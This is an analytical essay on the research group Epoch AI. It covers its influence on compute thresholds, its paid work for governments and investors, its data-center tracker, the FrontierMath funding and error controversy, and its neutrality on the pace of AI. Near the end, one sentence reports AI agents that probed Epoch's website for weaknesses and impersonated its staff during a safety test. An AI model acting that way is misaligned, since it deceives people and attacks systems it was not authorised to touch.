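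The 10^26 FLOP threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order is the best-known decision that Epoch may have influenced. Sevilla told Filan that he suspected the drafters had looked at Epoch's data, but he had no proof, and the threshold itself isn't evidence that they did. If the drafters wanted the next power of ten above the largest existing model, any estimate between 10^25 and 10^26 would have led to the same threshold, including one three times higher or lower than Epoch's 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. OpenAI could easily have given them an estimate that accurate. The drafters would also have wanted a growth rate, and Epoch's would have been harder to replace.

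President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Grok 4, which used about five times the threshold amount of compute, came out that July. So even if Epoch's data did shape the threshold, the federal rule had little time to do any good. California's legislators used 10^26 again in SB 53, their 2025 law on frontier AI, though they may simply have copied the figure from the order.

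The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses a systemic risk, so its developer has extra duties, such as assessing the model's dangers and reporting serious incidents. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 was already over this threshold.

Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute would have been a weak basis for a law. Its error band allows a true value anywhere from about 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so a legislator relying on it alone could not have been sure that the EU's compute threshold covered GPT-4. Nobody is known to have shown that the EU took the threshold from Epoch.

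### Advice to officials

Henshall notes that the Dutch government's vision for generative AI cites Epoch's work, as does a report on the safety of advanced AI that the British government commissioned. He also quotes Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, who considered Epoch's database invaluable to policymakers working on compute thresholds and said there was "no other database in the world which is that exhaustive and rigorous". Heim knows the subject well, but he belonged to Epoch's founding group and was still affiliated with it, and he did not name any rule that the database had changed.

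Epoch AI publishes a list of its collaborations and consultations, from which it may omit those worth less than $30,000. These are the entries for public bodies and investors:

| Client | Years | Work |
|---|---|---|
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2024/25 | Consultations |
| UK Advanced Research + Invention Agency | 2025 | Data on generations of AI chips |
| EU AI Office | 2026 | Technical consultations |
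| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | 2025 | Research on how reinforcement learning scales |
| Bridgewater Associates AIA Labs | 2025/26 | Consultations |

In *What is Epoch?*, Sevilla wrote that Epoch AI had worked repeatedly with the British science department "to inform their policy decisions". The department probably finds the advice useful, since it keeps coming back, and a citation alone wouldn't show that. But he also said that Epoch can't reveal the details of upcoming regulation, so the public knows least about the consultations most likely to have changed a law.

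The list omits the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which Epoch said in 2023 that it had advised. Perhaps the work was too small or unpaid. The EU AI Office is a more promising case because it supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Epoch AI doesn't say what the 2026 consultations covered. An obvious guess is the Act's compute threshold, since Grok 4 used about 50 times that much compute.

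### What investors pay for

Sequoia's global equities fund, which invests largely in listed companies, was the client, not the venture business that backs start-ups. Bridgewater's AIA Labs develops AI for the hedge fund's own investing.

Labs and investment funds could both read Epoch's public charts for free. If they paid for more, they presumably expected to learn something that wasn't in the charts. A lab that bought the same research on reinforcement learning could compare it with its own training runs, but an investment fund usually has none. Sevilla's argument that the labs already know most of this therefore does little to address worries about investors. Payment doesn't prove that a fund used the research, though, since it may pay for a second opinion and then ignore it.

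Good advice to investors speeds up AI only if it moves money to the people who build it. When a fund buys Nvidia shares from another shareholder, Nvidia receives nothing. A higher share price helps a company only indirectly, by making it easier to raise money later or pay staff in stock. By contrast, a bank that lends for a data center pays for the building and the chips. If the two funds on Epoch's list used its advice mainly to trade shares, they are a smaller worry than a lender would be.

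The private work also creates unequal access. When the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research, commissioned work on compute trends, it received a short private report on its own strategic questions, while Epoch AI released the data it had collected to everyone. A private consultation may leave the public with nothing new, and three of the five entries in the table are consultations. Epoch AI says it prioritizes projects with public outputs and treats others as exceptions.

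Some critics of open publication wanted to keep sensitive findings within a small circle of trusted people. A private report for a hedge fund also reaches only a few people, but they have access because the fund paid for it. If such a report contained something that could accelerate AI, it would have gone to a reader with the money and motive to act on it.

### From an essay to an investment fund

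Leopold Aschenbrenner's career provides the clearest link between Epoch's charts and an investor. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and in June 2024 published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI might plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Much of the argument consists of adding up orders of magnitude. Growth in training compute contributes about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms contribute about another half. Together they give

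10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10,

or tenfold growth each year in "effective compute", which comes to 10,000-fold over four years. Epoch measures both trends, and Sevilla has said that the essay relies heavily on its work, although he disagrees with Aschenbrenner's perspective. Aschenbrenner went on to start an investment fund that shares the essay's name and its expectations about AI.

This looks a lot like what Claybrough feared, but Aschenbrenner might have reached the same conclusion without Epoch. He had seen a leading lab from the inside as an OpenAI employee, and OpenAI had already published its own versions of both trends. His essay also treated electricity as a major constraint two months before Epoch published its 2024 bottleneck study. Epoch's data probably mattered more for persuading readers. A former employee can't cite a lab's internal figures, and outsiders are more likely to believe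 a trend line if they can look up the numbers behind it.

Sevilla said the same of *AI 2027*, a scenario warning that AI could escape human control. So Epoch's data helped both a future fund manager and people trying to alarm the public about the same trends.

In January 2025, Epoch AI received $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark. Epoch lists the award under Aschenbrenner's name, and the money came through Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. The award suggests that Aschenbrenner valued Epoch's work, but it doesn't show that his fund uses it to make trades.

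### Free figures about money

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives investors free estimates of what AI companies spend and earn and how many chips the industry buys. Financial news sites report some of these estimates. Wallstreetcn's *Is the Core of AI Competition Shifting from Talent Acquisition to Computing* (2026) reported that computing made up 57 to 70 percent of costs at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It also reported that all three were spending two to three times their revenue, which it called alarming. An investor could take that as a reason not to invest in them.

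Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* also examines whether a shortage of money could slow the growth of compute, and traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity. About $35 billion of it pays for systems built on Google's AI chips, with the chip company Broadcom conditionally supporting much of the debt in case Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion or so pays for data centers, and Google has promised similar support for that debt. A lender could learn from the study how others had divided the risk, and a developer could use it to plan its own borrowing. But the lenders in the example arranged much of the debt without the study, in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped and before Epoch's staff could write about the debt.

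On November 18, 2026, Epoch's staff published an analysis of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending had grown a little over fourfold a year, while OpenAI's was growing threefold. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, after what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. It isn't clear from the dates whether the analysis influenced anyone who bought shares. Investors also had an official source on Anthropic's costs, because a company has to publish its accounts before it sells shares to the public.

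By the standard applied to the thresholds, the evidence of a benefit to policy is about as strong as the evidence of a benefit to investment. Both governments and investors have cited Epoch and paid for its advice, but nobody has shown that any of them made a particular decision because of its work. This probably counts more against the policy benefit. Legislators hold hearings and publish their reasons, so if they had made a decision because of an Epoch chart, there would be a fair chance of finding that in the record, whereas funds have good reason to hide why they bought a share. Investors may therefore have used the data more than outsiders can tell, but so may ministries that took confidential advice.

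### Epoch's donors and its shares

Client fees are not Epoch's main income. Coefficient Giving gave about 96 percent of the money from donations of $70,000 or more for which Epoch AI lists a dollar figure. Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000 in 2026. If Epoch's managers felt pressure from a funder, it would more likely come from Coefficient Giving than from a hedge fund. Coefficient Giving set out to reduce the danger from AI, but if the critics are right that Epoch speeds up AI, it is paying for most of the work that does so.

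Epoch AI is also a small investor in AI, with some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It says any gains would give it more money "in scenarios when our work matters most". The stocks serve as a hedge because they should rise if AI grows quickly, when there would also be more to measure and explain. If AI stalls, Epoch would lose money on them, but its work would be less urgent.

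The holdings create a conflict of interest, because Epoch AI publishes estimates of chip demand and owns shares in companies that profit from that demand. It doesn't say how much it holds. If it hypothetically held $5 million of these shares and one of its studies raised their price by 1 percent, it would gain $50,000. That is less than the smallest donation it lists, and too little to justify damaging its reputation. A harder problem is that staff know a study's findings before anyone else does. A rule against trading shortly before publication would solve this, but Epoch AI doesn't mention one in its explanation of the holdings.

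### The public data-center tracker

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million for a public data-center tracker that Epoch AI had launched four months earlier with 13 American sites. By late November 2026, the tracker covered 96 sites, and Epoch AI put the combined capacity of their computing equipment at 15.1 gigawatts. With cooling and other overheads, the total is 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

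Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the staff get from a picture to a power figure. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, and use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat such units can remove. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, for which the model gives 210.5 megawatts. The staff could check this against a permit that states a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons a minute removes 4,396 watts of heat:

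144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW.

The staff estimate how much power the computers use by dividing the cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment. They expect such an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. They think the tracker covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent.

The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a data center model that also relies on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A large investor could have bought that model, so Epoch's free tracker makes more difference to people who can't pay, such as residents, local officials and most academics. The tracker also brings Epoch business, since its web page offers custom research and invites visitors to book a consultation.

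GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) introduced the tracker to people in commercial property, but this is another citation, not evidence that the tracker changed a decision. The best example of images changing what a company did didn't involve Epoch. According to a Federation of American Scientists study, photographs taken from a chartered plane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis, which had permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. The study's author, who had helped build Epoch's tracker, later counted 12 turbines on one of the tracker's satellite images from that October. Residents could now make the same check without hiring a plane, at least for sites the tracker covers.

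Satellite images can also test company announcements. In April 2025 the Emirati firm Khazna said the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows builders hadn't finished laying the foundations. The author used this case to argue that satellites could help governments monitor a future agreement on AI. Heim had been more doubtful, arguing with Konstantin Pilz in late 2024 that such images reveal little about how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they use. Epoch's cooling method partly answers the point about power. Its staff usually have to infer the chip type from what the site's owner has been buying.

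### Could the tracker help an attacker?

Nobody is known to have publicly objected to Epoch's tracker on security grounds, but someone might, because data centers have become targets in war. Balents (2026) reports in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then issued a list of dozens of other American-run targets. Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

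Saboteurs without drones might prefer less protected targets. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns that an attacker could interrupt service across a whole facility by damaging a substation, a power line or a cooling system, without approaching the data center itself. Epoch's staff outline substations and cooling equipment in color on some of their satellite images.

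A government planning an air strike would gain little from these images, because it has its own intelligence services and can buy commercial images for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A local saboteur can often see the substation from the road. The tracker would help an attacker more in choosing between sites, because it ranks them by computing capacity and often names the companies that use them. Epoch has already done the considerable work of collecting that information from permits and satellite images in dozens of places.

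*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a forum post summarizing a longer paper, uses Epoch's data to model such attacks. It estimates how far one country could delay another's progress toward superintelligence by bombing its computing centers. The author took the growth of the world's computing power from a separate forecast and used Epoch's data on clusters and data centers to estimate each country's share and how it was spread across sites. In the model, destroying even 90 percent of a country's existing compute causes little delay by itself, because new chips soon replace the old ones. Attacking chip factories as well as data centers works better, but would mean hitting several dozen targets, and the defender could recover much of the lost time by giving its surviving computers to its leading lab. The author expects a delay of roughly one to five years and concludes that relying on such strikes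 would be dangerous.

Epoch could leave the outlines of substations off its public images, which would inconvenience researchers a little and might hinder a careless saboteur slightly more. Delaying the images by six months would be less useful, because it would make construction harder for the public to follow and the images would still reveal the building's location once they were published.

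## Does open publication make the public picture of AI more accurate?

Sevilla's bet that more knowledge leads to better decisions depends on Epoch's figures being right, or on somebody correcting the wrong ones. Publishing openly should help, because outsiders can then recompute a trend, dispute an entry or notice that a forecast has failed. Epoch's staff used DeepMind's published work this way when they found the mistake in its Chinchilla formula.

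Epoch also keeps a public record of changes to its database of models. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that in June 2024 the staff began defining their confidence grades by 90 percent intervals, so anyone with an older copy can tell that the labels have changed meaning. Small repairs like this are easy, but forecasts are a harder test because the people who made them may prefer to forget them.

### When training text runs out

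Epoch's forecasts of when developers will run out of training data are a good test case, since the earliest date has already passed. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla et al., 2022) compared the amount of text developers train on with the amount that exists. In October 2022, the largest training sets held about 2 trillion words and were doubling in size about every 16 months. To estimate the stock of high-quality text, the team added up digitized books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed these made up 30 to 50 percent of a good training set. That gave about 9 trillion words, growing by 4 to 5 percent a year.

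The team projected demand in two ways. The historical projection extends the past growth of training sets. The compute projection starts from how much compute developers will be able to use, and asks how much text would make the best use of it. Under Chinchilla's scaling law, that amount grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. These are the median dates in *Will we run out of ML data?*, with 90 percent intervals, in decimal years (2024.5 is the middle of 2024):

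| Stock | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

Someone who quotes 2040 for low-quality text and 2046 for images is taking the later date from each row. For low-quality text, the choice of projection alone changes the date by eight years.

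A reader can check the high-quality date roughly by hand. Doubling every 15.8 months, the exact figure in the paper, is growth of 69 percent a year. If the stock grows by 4.5 percent, training sets catch up with it after

log(9 / 2) / log(1.69 / 1.045) ≈ 3.1 years,

which is late 2025. That agrees with the paper's summary, "likely before 2026", but it is over a year later than the median in the table. The team put its code online, so a reader who wants to know where the difference comes from can look.

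Readers can also catch simple errors. The paper's central estimate for the number of images on the internet is 4.36 trillion, but its 90 percent interval runs from 8.11 trillion to 23 trillion. A median can't fall outside its own interval, so one of the numbers must be wrong. The lower limit is probably ten times too high.

In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about 0.8 words per token, that is 12 trillion words, more than the 9 trillion high-quality words that Villalobos and colleagues thought existed. Demand for training data had grown about as fast as they expected, or a little faster, but they had badly underestimated the supply.

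Epoch's staff said so that June. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a revision with the same title, attributes the change to two findings by other researchers. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than hand-picked books and papers did, which raised the estimated stock about fivefold. Models could also go through the same text several times without much loss, which was worth another factor of 2 to 5. Applied to the old stock of about 10 trillion tokens, these give

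10 trillion × 5 × (2 to 5) = 100 to 250 trillion tokens.

The new central estimate was 300 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The staff now expected developers to use up the stock around 2028, and gave an 80 percent chance that it would happen between 2026 and 2032.

The 2022 interval for high-quality text ended in 2025, well before the new date. But the 2022 team had called its assumptions unrealistic and had suggested that automatic filters might find good text in poor sources. These caveats were a better guide than the interval, so readers who remembered only the date were left with the least reliable part of the study.

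Press coverage seems to have given many readers a less accurate picture of when AI companies could run out of training text. Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, reported that Stanford's AI Index, a widely read yearly survey, had just made headlines with the old forecast that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of the year. The leader of the study behind that forecast already believed that companies wouldn't really feel the shortage before the end of the decade. Two months later, the headline of PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* used "as early as 2026", the first year of the revised forecast's seven-year range, although the story gave the range as two to eight years.

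Epoch is not known to have revised the date since 2024, and it still looks reasonable. The staff calculated that the stock would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, provided developers kept to Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters. Grok 4, from July 2025, is the largest known run, at about a hundredth of that. At fivefold growth a year, the remaining distance takes

log(100) / log(5) ≈ 2.9 years,

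or until the middle of 2028. If no lab has secretly trained anything larger since Grok 4, growth has slowed and the date moves back. If developers use more text per parameter, as Meta did, it moves forward. With five times the Chinchilla ratio, Epoch's staff expected the text to run out in 2027.

Running out of text also wouldn't stop progress at once. The staff estimated that developers could keep training larger models on the same text, with gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute, before the gains leveled off. They expected new techniques, such as training on AI-written text, to succeed by then. AI progress so far shows no sign of the slowdown that the 2022 paper had warned was possible. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year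 for models that don't reason at length before answering.

### A new method for the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model, so that people can compare models that never took the same tests. It assumes that a model's score depends on its capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

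expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 150 should score

1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 72 percent.

On November 4, 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced that Epoch was changing how it fits these numbers. Epoch AI's *Publications* gives the reasons as "better-justified uncertainty estimates" and the ability to compare models directly. The new method is Bayesian, meaning it estimates a range of values that could plausibly have produced the observed scores. Epoch AI reports the average for each model, with a range that should contain the true value with 90 percent probability. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two models have no error range, and every other model's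 range describes its position relative to them.

A model gets an index value only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post that reuses Epoch's scores, shows why very high scores are less informative. In its simplified model, a score of 50 percent on the hardest FrontierMath problems implies an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 percent implies 176, give or take 4.

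Outside researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had built their own Bayesian index about two months before Epoch's switch, following an earlier version by Barry. In *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, they could explain exactly why their values differed from Epoch's. They had used more benchmarks, dropped eight that people find easy, added human test-takers, and scored each setting of a model separately, whereas Epoch takes the best result.

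They also argued that one scale isn't enough. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and about as well as guessing on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single number can rank both groups properly. They fitted four scales instead, but had little data to support them. They had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

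Better error ranges don't answer a more basic objection about the index's scale. Epoch AI holds that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the spacing between scores comes from the statistician's assumptions. The apparent speed-up in 2024 shows up in both the index and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, but the paper suggests it may be an artifact common to both. If so, the jump from 6 to 14 points a year is weaker evidence of faster progress than it seems. Publishing the method hasn't settled the dispute, but it has let critics identify the assumption they reject. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic can't examine the company's internal version of the index in the same way.

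### What FrontierMath's contributors didn't know

Epoch was much less open about FrontierMath. It published the benchmark in early November 2024, when existing models solved less than 2 percent of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25 percent. *bruce's Shortform* noted that Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper released that same day. This support became widely known in January, when an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that contributors had not been told about it, and Fortune (2025) covered the complaint.

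OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was keeping back. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the company had agreed verbally not to train on the material. A reader told him to get that in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse.

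Besiroglu also presented the held-back set as a safeguard, but Epoch's staff hadn't finished it. The Nobel-winning economist Paul Romer wanted to see how o3 did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he called the messaging "muddled" and pointed out that OpenAI would also own the statements of the held-back problems and lack only their solutions.

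Even a finished set of 50 could have caught only a large effect. If a model's true success rate is 25 percent, chance alone will often move its score on 50 problems by

2 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 12 percentage points

in either direction. A model that had memorized most of the other answers would stand out. One that had gained a few points from OpenAI's access would not.

OpenAI said it hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, and it had probably had the problems for only a few months. But the next result, for o3-mini, made the company harder to trust. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that OpenAI reported a score of 32 percent while Epoch reported 11. On a test of about 300 problems, chance would rarely explain more than a few points of that gap. The commenter acknowledged that it is hard to get a model's best performance, so the testing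 setup could explain the gap without any cheating. Outsiders couldn't check, because the problems were private and OpenAI was the only company that had them.

In June 2025, Sevilla wrote for Epoch AI that this arrangement had "diminished confidence" in the results of OpenAI's models. He also called it a mistake to have told only the contributors who explicitly asked about OpenAI's funding. This is hard to reconcile with Besiroglu's explanation in January that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funder. Perhaps the contributors who asked learned only that some AI lab was paying.

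Sevilla announced new rules along with the admission. Epoch would own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by letting any company use them for a fee. It would tell all contributors who the funders were, and name those funders publicly when it released a benchmark. The rules address both complaints, but only for new benchmarks. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, as Epoch AI now discloses in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

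### Errors that outsiders couldn't find

Keeping FrontierMath's problems private also made its errors harder for outsiders to find. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems. To be conservative, the staff assumed that 10 percent had errors. That left about 20 percent that were sound but probably too hard for the models of the time.

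The following May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the staff believed most of the flags were right. On June 12, 2026, they released a corrected version with 135 problems fixed and 12 removed, together 42 percent of the original 350. A wrong answer key makes a problem look impossible, so if a third had fatal errors, there may have been hardly any problems left that were sound but too hard.

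According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The original benchmark was therefore mostly reliable for comparing models, but it understated what AI could do. The staff published a changelog and kept the old version available, so anyone can compare the old and new results. But only twelve of the problems are public. Had the full set been open, thousands of mathematicians could have looked for mistakes in it, as the replicators did with DeepMind's chart.

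Epoch had a good reason to keep the problems private, since a model may learn the answers to public ones in training. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a newer benchmark that avoids this difficulty. Its 68 mathematical problems were unsolved as of that August, so there was no answer key to leak or get wrong. Epoch's staff stated the problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof.

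### The silence about risk

Accurate figures can still give a false impression if something important is missing. Epoch's managers decided not to talk about AI risk publicly, which also ruled out public work on measuring it. In his early 2025 reply to Claybrough, Sevilla said that the managers disagreed among themselves, feared alienating skeptical stakeholders, and had weaker evidence than they were comfortable writing about. He was speaking for himself and warned that other managers might not endorse his account.

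Claybrough had already noted that two of his innocent explanations conflicted. One was that Epoch said what it believed, without being selective, and the other was that it kept quiet about risk to protect its influence.

The argument that followed was mostly about the podcast that had puzzled Claybrough. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, expected its listeners to know the arguments about risk already and thought that mentioning risk every time would be "annoying and preachy". The critic who worried about what listeners would infer agreed that not every episode had to mention risk, but found it weird that none did. Someone else answered that plenty of other well-informed people voice their worries in public, and that visible disagreement encourages listeners to look into the question themselves.

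How much a listener infers depends on what they know about the speakers. Suppose a listener thinks that worried experts would mention risk in 80 percent of such conversations and unworried ones in 30 percent. Hearing nothing then multiplies the odds that the speakers are worried by

0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29,

which takes someone who started at 50 percent down to about 22. A listener who knows that Epoch avoids the subject whatever its staff believe learns nothing from the silence, and stays at 50. Nanda's reply therefore works for people who know Epoch well. Knowing the arguments about risk isn't quite enough, because such a listener can still misjudge what Epoch's staff think of them.

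Sevilla said that nobody at Epoch was dismissive of AI risk, but that its more charismatic and outspoken people tended to be more skeptical. This helps the critics, because anyone who judged the staff by the podcast would have underestimated their concern even if risk had come up. He also defended the episode because, toward the end, the speakers discussed how biological humans might own a shrinking share of the economy. He offered this as the kind of risk communication to expect from Epoch, based on ideas it has studied. As he said, a shrinking share is compatible with both an AI takeover and a peaceful transition, and a listener could easily miss that the discussion was a warning.

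In June 2025, Epoch AI promised to share "what the data says" in every case and not to adjust it to suit a story. Taken literally, the promise allows Epoch to say nothing about catastrophe. A chart of chip sales is just as accurate without a paragraph on that subject, and every research group has to choose what to cover.

Weak evidence seems to be the reason that best fits the standard, but Epoch has published very uncertain numbers before. Its estimate of the compute needed to replace human workers covered a hundred-trillion-fold range. It polled some of its staff and took the geometric mean to get its 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040, according to a footnote in *Will we run out of ML data?*. The staff could run the same poll about AI risk and publish every answer, which would also make the managers' disagreement useful to readers.

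The worry about alienating people is the hardest to reconcile with the standard, because it concerns the audience's reaction rather than the data. Avoiding talk of risk may be a sensible way to keep skeptical officials reading, but the public needs to know about that decision to interpret what Epoch leaves out. Sevilla disclosed it in a forum comment. In his official account of Epoch a few months later, he wrote that the staff were split on whether advancing AI would benefit society and that the organization was neutral, but he didn't mention the decision. One more sentence would have prevented most of the false inference, though it would also have drawn the skeptics' attention to the subject.

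Sevilla had said that Epoch AI might talk more about risks if it gathered more evidence of them. In November 2026, Epoch published some firsthand evidence in a report on AI agents that had probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during another organization's safety test.

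## Is faster AI progress a harm that a research group should avoid?

When ofer asked in 2022 how Epoch handled work that might get people excited about scaling, Sevilla answered that the staff would withhold anything whose harm outweighed its benefits. That rule could only keep Epoch from publishing work that sped up AI if the staff considered faster progress a harm. By June 2025, Epoch officially took no view on this. Sevilla wrote in *What is Epoch?* that the staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would ultimately benefit society, and that Epoch was "decidedly neutral" on the question. It would continue projects that sped AI up or slowed it down, as long as their main purpose was public understanding. Epoch still had a nearly identical statement on its funding page in November 2026.

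### Giving speed a weight of zero

A publisher who cares about both public understanding and the speed of AI has to add the two together:

value of publishing = U + w × d

Here U is the value of the gain in understanding, d is how many days sooner more capable AI arrives because of the publication, and w is the value of each of those days. The sign of w is negative for people who fear advanced AI and positive for people who want its benefits soon.

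Suppose a study has a U of 10 and brings AI forward by three days. Someone who thinks each day does 5 units of harm gets 10 − 15 = −5 and would withhold it. A neutral organization sets w, the harm per day, to zero, so it gets 10 and publishes. It would still get 10 if the study brought AI forward by a year. Under Epoch's neutral policy, proof that the study had helped a lab would therefore be no reason to regret publishing it. Whether the labs already had the findings doesn't matter either, because that affects only d, which is multiplied by zero.

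A few months earlier, Sevilla had written as though it did, when he told Claybrough that some of Epoch's work involved "tradeoffs". But he may just have been using his readers' terms, since he said in the same comment that he would like slightly faster development.

Epoch is neutral about how fast AI progresses, but it could still withhold a finding that would do other harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Claybrough, however, was worried about faster progress, which Epoch doesn't count as a harm.

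The value of w can differ from zero even when the staff is split. If half think each day of acceleration is worth 1 and the other half think it is worth −9, the average is −4. Zero would be right only if the two camps saw equally large stakes, or if the organization had a separate reason not to take sides. Epoch gives such a reason, saying it wants to supply everyone with trustworthy data without pushing an agenda.

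### Sevilla's own view of speed

Sevilla's personal opinion has moved further than the organization's. In October 2024, he said on AXRP that he was "very confused" about how fast AI should go. He thought going slowly would leave more time to think, but going quickly, at least for a while, might sooner produce AI that could help researchers align later systems. Which he favored changed from day to day. He was pleasantly surprised by how sensibly governments had responded to the short-term risks, but found the long-term ones very hard to think about.

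By early 2025, he leaned toward faster AI progress. He told Claybrough that he took AI risks seriously but had grown more skeptical of them over two years, after seeing how society reacted to AI and taking part in several risk evaluations. AI had also developed more gradually than he had expected a decade earlier. He worried less about a violent takeover than about the concentration of AI development and how ordinary humans would keep their wealth in the very long run. He wanted AI to come soon enough to benefit his parents, his friends and himself, and would accept "a certain but not unbounded amount of risk" for that. He felt very nervous about this position and called his beliefs brittle.

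That April, he wrote on Twitter that on net he supported faster development. He put the chance that AI would turn out bad for humans overall at 15 percent. He said he would refuse to wait 100 years to cut that chance to 1 percent, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then, but he would seriously consider waiting if it cut the chance by a factor of 100, to 0.15 percent. He didn't think anyone was likely to face such a choice. The example is a little odd because waiting would remove 14 percentage points of risk in the first case and 14.85 in the second, so someone who would seriously consider one should find the other nearly as tempting.

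Sevilla told forum users that these views were his own and that his colleagues held a range of others. He thought this range helped Epoch work out what would happen. He also wrote that he shouldn't be the one to decide such matters for everyone.

An outsider would have trouble telling whether Epoch follows its director's opinion or its official neutrality. If U is positive, a publisher will publish whether its w is zero or slightly positive. The difference in w would change the decision only for a project that sped up AI but taught the public almost nothing. Epoch's rule about the main purpose of its projects forbids such a project, and taking one on would be strong evidence that Epoch isn't neutral.

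### How much future people count

Sevilla's mention of his family annoyed some readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. One compared him to a politician, who may love his mother but shouldn't give her interests extra weight when he votes on a law. Another replied that nothing Epoch does could help Sevilla's relatives without helping everyone else alive, so he was really favoring present people over future ones.

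A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, so that getting it a year sooner saves 60 million lives. Suppose also that the hurry raises the chance of human extinction by r. Extinction would cost the lives of about 8 billion people now alive and prevent the existence of F future people. If each of them counts equally, the gain and the loss balance when

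r = 60 million / (8 billion + F).

If F, the number of future people, is zero, speeding up AI progress is worth an added risk of up to 0.75 percent. The limit falls to about 0.06 percent if F is 100 billion, and to one in a million if F is 60 trillion.

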